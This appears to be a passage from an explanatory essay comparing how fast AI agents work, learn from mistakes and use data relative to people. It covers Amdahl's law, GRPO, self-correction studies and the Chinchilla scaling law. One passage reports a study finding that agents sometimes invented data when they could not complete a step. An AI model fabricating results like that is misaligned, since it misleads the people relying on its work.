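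The 88 hours can't be fairly compared with the time that two mathematicians had spent on related problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year before a breakthrough in August. But they were using AI heavily themselves, so their time doesn't show how long unaided people would take. OpenAI also began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which is valuable information when nobody knows whether a problem is within reach. The company says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

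The effort was expensive in total but cheap per hour. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. The actual cost of running the unreleased model may be quite different.

### Timing people and agents on the same work

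A fair comparison of speed gives people and agents the same assignment, holds them to the same standard and measures the time until the work is acceptable. Zora Wang and colleagues came close to this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared people and agents on assignments in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data when they couldn't complete a step. Models have improved much since then, so the gap in quality may have narrowed. The result still shows that timing an agent only until it stops can overstate its speed, because the work may not yet be acceptable.

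Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes and an agent 7. If the analyst then spends 20 minutes checking each of the agent's reports and has to rewrite one in four from scratch, the average time per usable report is 7 + 20 + 15, or 42 minutes. The office gets its reports only about 1.4 times as fast, even though the agent drafts them more than eight times as fast as the analyst.

Companies often publish AI speeds without human times for comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations of the delays a user would experience. They show that Astra is faster than its predecessor, but not whether it is faster than a person, because OpenAI gives no human time. An office worker might take ten minutes or three hours over the same tasks. METR's task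 lengths don't provide this comparison either, because they record only how long people take.

### The part of a job that doesn't speed up

Even a very fast agent speeds up only the part of a job that it does. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 80% of a job runs 50 times faster, the whole job runs 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6, times faster.

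| Share of the job that speeds up | 50 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 99.99 |

For a job that is 80% thinking, thinking 50 times faster saves almost as much time as thinking a million times faster. If developing a new glue takes 100 days, with 80 spent on design and analysis and 20 on letting samples set, thinking 50 times faster cuts the total to 21.6 days. Doubling the speed of thought again would save less than a day, while halving the setting time would save ten.

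Experiments are often the slow part, because cells take time to divide and crops take a season to grow. Designing a power station faster doesn't make its concrete harden sooner. Other people also take time to read a proposal, agree to a contract or decide whether they trust a result. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, waiting ten minutes for a colleague's reply would feel like waiting 19 years.

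More copies of a machine can help with some of these delays. A laboratory with enough equipment can test 1,000 glues at once instead of one after another, though each sample still needs its full time to set. Testing in parallel doesn't help when the result of one test determines what to test next.

Defenders of very rapid progress can fairly object that the formula assumes people keep doing the job in the same way, whereas a fast thinker might reorganise it. Such a thinker could replace some physical tests with calculations, or study the existing results closely enough to need fewer new ones. Some experiments run on computers and get faster too. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and it expects Ultrafast to let them repeat that cycle several times in a working day.

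Fields differ greatly in how much of their work faster thinking can't speed up. Pure mathematics has almost no such work, since a proof needs no samples and a computer can check it, so the Navier–Stokes result came from a field where fast thinking is unusually useful. A drug trial that follows patients for two years will take two years no matter how quickly someone designs it.

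## How a machine learns from its mistakes

A system built on a language model can learn from a mistake in three ways. Training can adjust its weights towards a known right answer, reinforcement learning can make its better attempts more likely, and the system can correct itself during a session without changing its weights. Each way depends on a different kind of feedback. A claim that machines learn from mistakes faster than people could refer to any of the three.

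### Changing a weight by gradient descent

The simplest network has one weight and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output, called the target, is 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 2, or 1, which is too low by 2.

The training program first turns the mistake into a single number, the loss. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (1 − 3)², or 4. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as the weight changes:

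gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.1:

new weight = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The output is now 2.6 and the loss has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second step would bring the output to 2.92. Bigger steps can overshoot the target. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have taken the output to 5.8, further from the target than it was at the start.

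A language model has billions of weights, so the program works backwards through the layers to find a gradient for each one. It also uses the logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Ordinary text supplies a target at every token, so the program can correct each wrong prediction, but only if somebody has already written the right answer.

### Rewarding whole attempts

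For many tasks nobody has written out a good answer, but a program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning needs only the check. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question.
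2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread).
4. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

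An older method trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt should go. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by using the average score of a group of attempts at the same question instead. Training with 64 attempts per question raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a test of competition mathematics.

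The advantages depend on how many attempts in the group succeed. In this table, the last column multiplies the number of successes by the advantage of each:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
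| 8 | 0 | None to score | 0 |

A model trained this way learns from its failures on a question only when it has a success to compare them with. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method treats an attempt that went wrong in the last line the same as one that went wrong in the first.

Groups without a success are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. For groups of 16 attempts, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the figure as 18.5%, or 2.8% if the model solves the problem 20% of the time. A better starting model therefore wastes fewer attempts, which is one way Brockman could be right that it learns faster from its own mistakes.

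Problems that a model never solves are often the ones its developers most want it to learn. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses the term "exploration stagnation" for a model's inability to get beyond what it could already sometimes do. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. This is weak evidence that such failures harm learning, because a worse model would fail more often and score lower anyway.

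Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, offers better evidence because he changed the training and measured the effect. He gave models the opening of a correct solution and let them finish it. During training he adjusted the length of this opening to keep the success rate near 50%, where the total push in the table is largest, and then withdrew the help. With the same amount of computing, apart from some one-off preparation, a small model trained this way solved 2.1 times as many new problems unaided as one trained with ordinary GRPO. However, the method requires correct solutions, which in this case another AI model had written.

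### Working out which step was to blame

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which step caused a success or failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may take several wrong steps before it reaches the right answer, and training then reinforces those steps too.

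The method can still work because many of these accidents cancel out. Suppose that in the group with two successes, the model began one successful attempt and three failed ones by restating the question, which made no difference to the result. The pushes on that habit are +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which add up to about zero. But if the habit had appeared in both successes and only one failure, training would have reinforced it with a net push of about +2.9. Such flukes even out only over many groups, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many attempts.

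Longer attempts make it harder to tell which actions led to success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens per attempt on a mathematics competition, and that agents in one software-engineering test averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on its third turn, dozens of sensible actions afterwards receive the same penalty.

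One remedy, which DeepSeek also tried, is to have another model score each step. This gives more detailed feedback, but the scores are only as good as that model. A more reliable test is to return to the exact situation before a step, try a different step and compare the results.

Records of past attempts can't always replace that test, as Zhang proves with a small mathematical example. In an invented case, an agent restarts a server whenever it is overloaded, the server never crashes, and the log doesn't record the load. Perhaps each restart prevented a crash. Or perhaps the server would have recovered anyway, and a restart on a quiet day would have caused a crash. The log is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show whether restarting prevents crashes or can cause them.

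### Correcting a mistake within a session

An agent can also correct a mistake during a task by reading an error message or its own earlier notes and then choosing a different action.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop programs and websites. In one example, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's site. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. The web tasks used a different model and harness, so the gap may not come from the tasks themselves.

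Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error. When they fixed only some errors, they completed 18%, which is no better than the 21% they completed when they fixed none.

There is also some evidence that agents learned from these recoveries. After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reused what had worked. That may be true, but some types of error are easier to fix than others. An agent that recovers from an easy type once will probably do so again, whether or not it learned anything.

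How the harness presents an error also affects how well a model recovers from it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models and found that the same error text could lead to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. Presenting the error as a new message from the user, while keeping the failed exchange in view, raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones.

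### Finding a mistake without outside help

A model has more trouble finding a mistake when it has only its own answer to look at than when it gets an error message. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Part of that rise was automatic, because the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

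That finding is now history, because developers have since trained models to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model on examples of successful corrections. It mostly learned to leave its answers alone, or to fix the kinds of mistakes in the examples but not its own. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts, with a bonus when the second attempt improved on the first. The program had the correct answers during training, but the model had no such help in the test:

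| Share of mathematics problems | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Right at the second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answer put right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answer spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |

The second attempt used to lower the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and now raised it by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. The model had mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

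Later reasoning models write long chains of thought that often include self-checking phrases. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and together they added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But this method doesn't count mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that the models often corrected them, even without special training in long reasoning. The two results are compatible if most useful correction happens before the model settles on an answer.

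A review is also more likely to help when the model can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested models on SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the list. On SAT, a review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across five models, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. On harder general reasoning and expert questions, models spoiled up to 13%.

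A model's starting accuracy matters too. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the effect of a review:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a review repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 18.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost a point because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil.

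Zhang tested 29 open models. Reviewing answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models also gain less because their remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to correct. The strongest of its three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30 errors, too few to establish this.

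None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages may be out of date. The difficulty probably remains, though, since Epoch AI found in November that leading models preferred their own work.

Outside feedback helps even when it isn't a full correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of problems with a user's comments and 70% without them, while a small model fixed 53% with them and 26% without. But *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models don't always make full use of outside feedback, and that overconfidence, familiarity with the material and the complexity of the reasoning did not explain why.

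### Tasks that a machine can check and repeat

All three ways of learning need a signal that shows the mistake. Gradient descent on text uses the actual next token, reinforcement learning uses a score, and an agent at work uses an error message or a check it can run itself. If an agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and no error message or check reveals it, the agent has no reason to correct it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* found no measurable gain from improved error messages on a set of 24 tasks that included silent damage to data.

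In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that training requires both a signal and a "grindable" field, meaning one where a developer can run many attempts cheaply from the same starting point. Programming meets both conditions because a developer can remove a feature from a piece of software, give identical copies to a thousand agents and run automatic tests on what they write.

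Computer use meets the first condition but not yet the second. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same real checkout because the shop would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use had improved more slowly than programming, though he also mentions a shortage of good visual training data. Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. Building them takes a lot of labour, but he expects AI to do more of it as it gets better at programming, and computer use to improve quickly as a result.

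Running a business is much harder to turn into a practice task. The result may take years to arrive, and nobody can restart the same company in the same market to see what a different decision would have done. Starting eight companies at once wouldn't produce a proper group for GRPO either, because they might compete for the same customers. Credit assignment is also especially hard, because thousands of decisions contribute to a single profit figure.

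Patel's argument is strongest for learning by reinforcement on the task itself. AI companies are betting that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will become good at general problem solving, and could then learn an unfamiliar business from what it reads in its context window. Patel accepts that whether this will work is an open question. People also transfer skills, and can learn to run a company without first founding many others. The bet would fail if skills from short, tidy exercises didn't carry over to long, messy projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that a model can get worse when it has to handle longer contexts than it trained on, which Patel admits is only a hint of this problem.

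### How people combine watching and doing

People learn from slow, unrepeatable experience all the time. Karpathy's explanation is that after solving a problem, a person reviews the work and decides which parts went well, instead of reinforcing all of it. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives a broader account based on research into how children and animals learn. It divides learning into observation, action and a control system that decides when to use each.

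Learning by observation means building a picture of how the world works by watching it. Infants do this before they can do much else. At six months they can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. They also show surprise at apparently impossible events, which suggests that they had predicted something else. A failed prediction gives the learner something to learn from, even when nobody gives a reward. But it is hard to tell causes from coincidences by observation alone.

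Learning by action means trying something and seeing what happens. Children learn to walk largely this way, by rolling, crawling and falling over, rather than by first copying how adults move. Action can reveal causes and produce new solutions, but it usually takes many attempts. Watching and acting each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A child who has watched how a toy works has fewer things to try, and then learns things from handling it that watching alone would have missed.

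Language models also learn in both ways, by observation when they predict the next token and by action in reinforcement learning. According to Dupoux and colleagues, the main difference is who controls the learning. Engineers choose the data, set the rewards and decide when to move to the next stage, while a toddler with a new toy can switch at any moment between playing with it, watching another child and asking for help. They conclude that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. This is a fair description of the weights, but it is too strong if a correction within a session counts as learning.

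Their account doesn't test people against machines, so it doesn't show that people learn faster. The control system they propose for future AI is a sketch that nobody has built in full. They also suggest that evolution fixed its basic rules, though they acknowledge this may seem extreme because people pick up new ways of learning at school.

The idea of control describes something engineers now do for machines. Infants look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, so they choose material they can learn from. Beliaev's training program similarly kept the success rate on problems at about 50%, but he had to choose that target and supply the solutions.

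## Comparing how much data people and machines need

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel estimated the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. If a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour while awake, they take in about 200 million words in 18 years. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as many tokens as the person's total in words, and training on 100 trillion uses 500,000 times as many.

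Patel treats a word and a token as the same thing. At three-quarters of a word per token, the ratios fall to 75,000 and 375,000, which hardly affects the argument. The human figure is less certain. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has encountered 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 million to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models. By those figures, a model could be trained on anywhere from 10,000 to 1 million times as many words as a young child encounters.

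### Driving and robot control

Patel makes the same argument about driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours of practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues the opposite case, reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves and that Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion with its supervised driving software. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in that time. Waymo's cars have driven over 300,000 times as far, and Tesla's nearly 17 million times.

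The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how things move. Patel says that even if all of that counts as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Judged by mileage, his claim holds for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Driving Tesla's miles at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long, but driving Waymo's would take only about 70 times as long. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would close much of the difference between the two companies. Mileage is only a rough measure of training data, because a company need not train on every mile its cars drive.

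Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. He gives no source for either figure, and the figure for people leaves out the practice they have had using their own two arms since infancy.

### Evolution as earlier training

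A common objection is that evolution has already trained people for hundreds of millions of years, whereas a new network starts from nothing. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He counts its roughly 3 billion letters as 3 gigabytes, but each letter is one of only four, so it needs just two bits, and the true figure is about 750 megabytes. By his rough estimate, the leading models have 5 trillion weights, which take up 5,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

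Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained model's weights. Patel thinks it passed on good settings for learning and good signals about what to learn. That still gives evolution a larger role than it might seem, because a short description can save a learner a great deal of data. The fact that objects still exist when hidden takes one sentence to state, and a learner that starts with it doesn't have to work it out from examples.

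Patel also replies that evolution might explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to catch up with an educated adult, but not why it needs so much more data for each new skill after this basic training. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He says AI companies use hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

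This is a good argument, but its evidence is what companies buy, and a company that can afford 100 experts may hire them even if ten would be enough. The LessWrong essay also points out that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, although this learning happens within a session and doesn't change the model's weights.

### Sight and sound as extra data

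Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. The LessWrong essay estimates how much arrives through the eyes by correcting Yann LeCun's calculation. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second. Both eyes see much the same scene, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 12 million bits a second. By age 12, a child has been awake for 200 million seconds and has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that collection.

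Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the model does. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Much of the problem is that the optic nerve keeps sending signals even while a child stares at a wall. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and networks differ, calls the raw rate meaningless because most of the input is repetitive and easy to predict.

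People born blind offer a way to avoid the counting problem, because they lack the largest stream of data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brains and AI safety, recalls that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he didn't check the figure. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth of the information in the text collection, yet has learned to talk and reason. But according to the LessWrong essay, the other senses together might carry as much data as vision, in which case the blind child would still have received far more data than the model.

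Byrnes also mentions people who are both deaf and blind, which strengthens the argument, although they still have touch. Patel adds that deaf people manage on far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure, and a deaf child in a signing family may see language all day. These cases show that people can do without sight or hearing, but they are weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole contributes little.

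Some evidence suggests that words alone leave out part of what children learn from. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. This fits the idea that children learn meanings partly by looking and touching, but the gap may also arise because synthetic text states more facts than parents do.

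### Larger models and the Chinchilla law

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Perhaps a big enough model would need no more data than a person. Patel tests this idea with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- Loss is the average penalty for the probabilities the model gives to the next token, so lower is better.
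- E is 1.69, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of weights. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens. The data term, B/D^β, shrinks as the data grow, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The effect of unlimited size follows in four steps:

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A compute-optimal model has the mix of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a given number of operations.
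2. At a fixed cost, 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by about α per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about β per cent. At the best mix these changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term.
3. If N grows without limit, the size term disappears. The loss stays the same if the data term rises to 1.82 times its old value.
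4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

In general the factor is (1 + β/α)^(1/β). The same reasoning gives the saving for any finite increase in size:

| Increase in model size | Reduction in data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
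| Unlimited | 8.5 times |

Patel rounds the limit to about 10 and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. A later fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at about 0.353, gives 7.1. If one synapse counts as one weight, which is a very loose assumption, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is 20 times as large as a model with 5 trillion weights. By this law, the brain's size would account for a factor of 4.5, leaving a factor of more than 20,000 of the original 100,000 unexplained.

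The calculation doesn't establish Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve, because it holds the loss constant, and people don't match models on loss. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2, a small early model, predicts the next token better than people do. Given little data, people are better than models at understanding and using language, but the formula doesn't measure those abilities. The derivation does show that, if the law holds, making today's models bigger won't let them reach their present loss using only as many words as a person encounters.

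### What happens when the data run out

The Chinchilla law describes models that read their data about once. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions got worse as the gap in computing widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted. The law therefore has the least evidence behind it when it is applied to an infinitely large model.

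*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how to train models when data are scarce and computing is plentiful. The models were limited to 200 million tokens of text, about 150 million words, which is not far from Patel's figure for a person. They were trained on the same text many times. With standard settings, too many weights or too many passes eventually raised the loss on new text because the models fitted the training text too closely, a problem called overfitting.

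Kim and colleagues fixed the problem by increasing weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting by repeatedly shrinking the weights towards zero. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions, which is called ensembling. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much data to match the best ensemble they trained. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated a factor of 5.17.

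The estimated limit was still a loss of 3.17, compared with about 1.9 if the data were also unlimited. A loss of 3.17 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 4%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. So even with these methods, a model trained on roughly as many words as a person encounters predicts text much less accurately than one trained on plenty of text.

Newer scaling laws account for overfitting. One version adds a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes over the data and with the size of the model. Under that law, an infinitely large model trained on its data twice would have an infinite loss. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that the law predicted that more computing would worsen results beyond a modest budget. They traced this to the lack of ensembling and to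 settings that earlier researchers had held fixed at every scale. After they changed both, the loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens it reached just under 3.20, compared with 3.35 for the earlier method.

*q0* (2026) reports a larger reduction in data on Slowrun, a contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on computing. Its baseline matched reference models trained on about ten times as much data, 1 billion tokens. These projects use overlapping techniques, so we can't multiply their reductions. A tenfold reduction would lower Patel's ratio from 100,000 to one to 10,000 to one.

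### The case for prior knowledge

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because they compare a person who already knows a great deal with an untrained network. On this view, a new driver needs only 30 hours of practice because they are adapting nearly two decades of learning about space, objects and other people.

Statisticians call such knowledge a prior, meaning what a learner expects before seeing the data. Suppose a learner must find the right rule among a million equally likely ones, and each example rules out half of those left. The learner will need about 20 examples. A learner whose prior has narrowed the choice to four needs only two, even if both use the same learning method.

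The essay adds several other explanations:

- AI companies have had plenty of text, so they have had little reason to economise on it.
- A car has to carry its own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. That is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses, and smaller models need more data.
- People can rehearse actions in their heads, and some programs can too. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how a game will respond and plans with those predictions. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on 26 Atari games was above the human benchmark, though on nine of them the human score still beat every program in the comparison.

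The essay concludes that known techniques could close most of the gap, usually by spending more computing on each example.

Byrnes doesn't accept that rehearsal removes the difference. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would count all of them even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. He also proposes a fairer test of driving, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours on the road. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of Waymo's and Tesla's methods.

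The essay's author replied that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is far more than 30 hours but much less than a teenager's whole life. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if it is right, most of the gap in driving does come from what the teenager already knows.

### Taking knowledge away from people

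*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players rely on what they already know. The researchers redrew a simple platform game so that familiar cues no longer helped. Different versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, used a patterned background to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, or turned the whole scene on its side. Players usually needed about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 when the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once.

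Visual clutter could have caused some of that delay, since it would make the game harder for any player. In a partial check on a smaller, related game, hiding the meaning and use of objects barely slowed a learning program, which had never relied on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge makes people about ten times faster at this kind of game. It doesn't show that people with no prior knowledge would learn no faster than a machine, because players of the hardest version still knew how to see, how to press keys and that objects tend to persist.

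### Giving knowledge to machines

The opposite experiment gives a machine prior knowledge. A reader of the LessWrong essay cited *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), whose program starts with general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. The reader said it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. Another reader objected that the program isn't a deep neural network, so it can't show what such networks would do with the same knowledge. Both have a point. The result suggests that the right prior knowledge can make up for an ordinary learning method, but people chose that knowledge by hand, and it suited the games.

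In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) gave a neural network a much less specific prior. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a different small random program, so the model couldn't memorise any one "language" and had to learn to work out each new one from the start of its sequence.

They then fixed the weights and gave the model Wikipedia pages in six languages. At first it needed 8 bits to encode each byte, which is no better than guessing among the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. In English, a million bytes is about 200,000 words, or roughly 100 hours at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.

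This is strong evidence that a model can get a useful head start in learning language from data that contains no language. It also weakens the argument from the genome's size, since a short program generated all the training sequences. But the model still had to process 150 billion bytes to learn the prior, and the researchers chose the generator's final settings based on how well the model did on real languages. The model also predicted text less well than current models do, and predicting Wikipedia falls far short of what a child can do with language, such as asking for a drink and understanding the answer.

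### Learning new image categories

In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) tried to give people and networks the same task and similar starting knowledge. The six networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to stand in for a person's experience of seeing. The researchers generated images of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects in three categories. People and networks went through the same 36 labelled images six times, and after each round they classified 51 images they hadn't seen before.

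| Learner | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| People, final round | 75.4% |
| Older networks, best round | 74.6% |
| Newer networks, best round | 83.1% |

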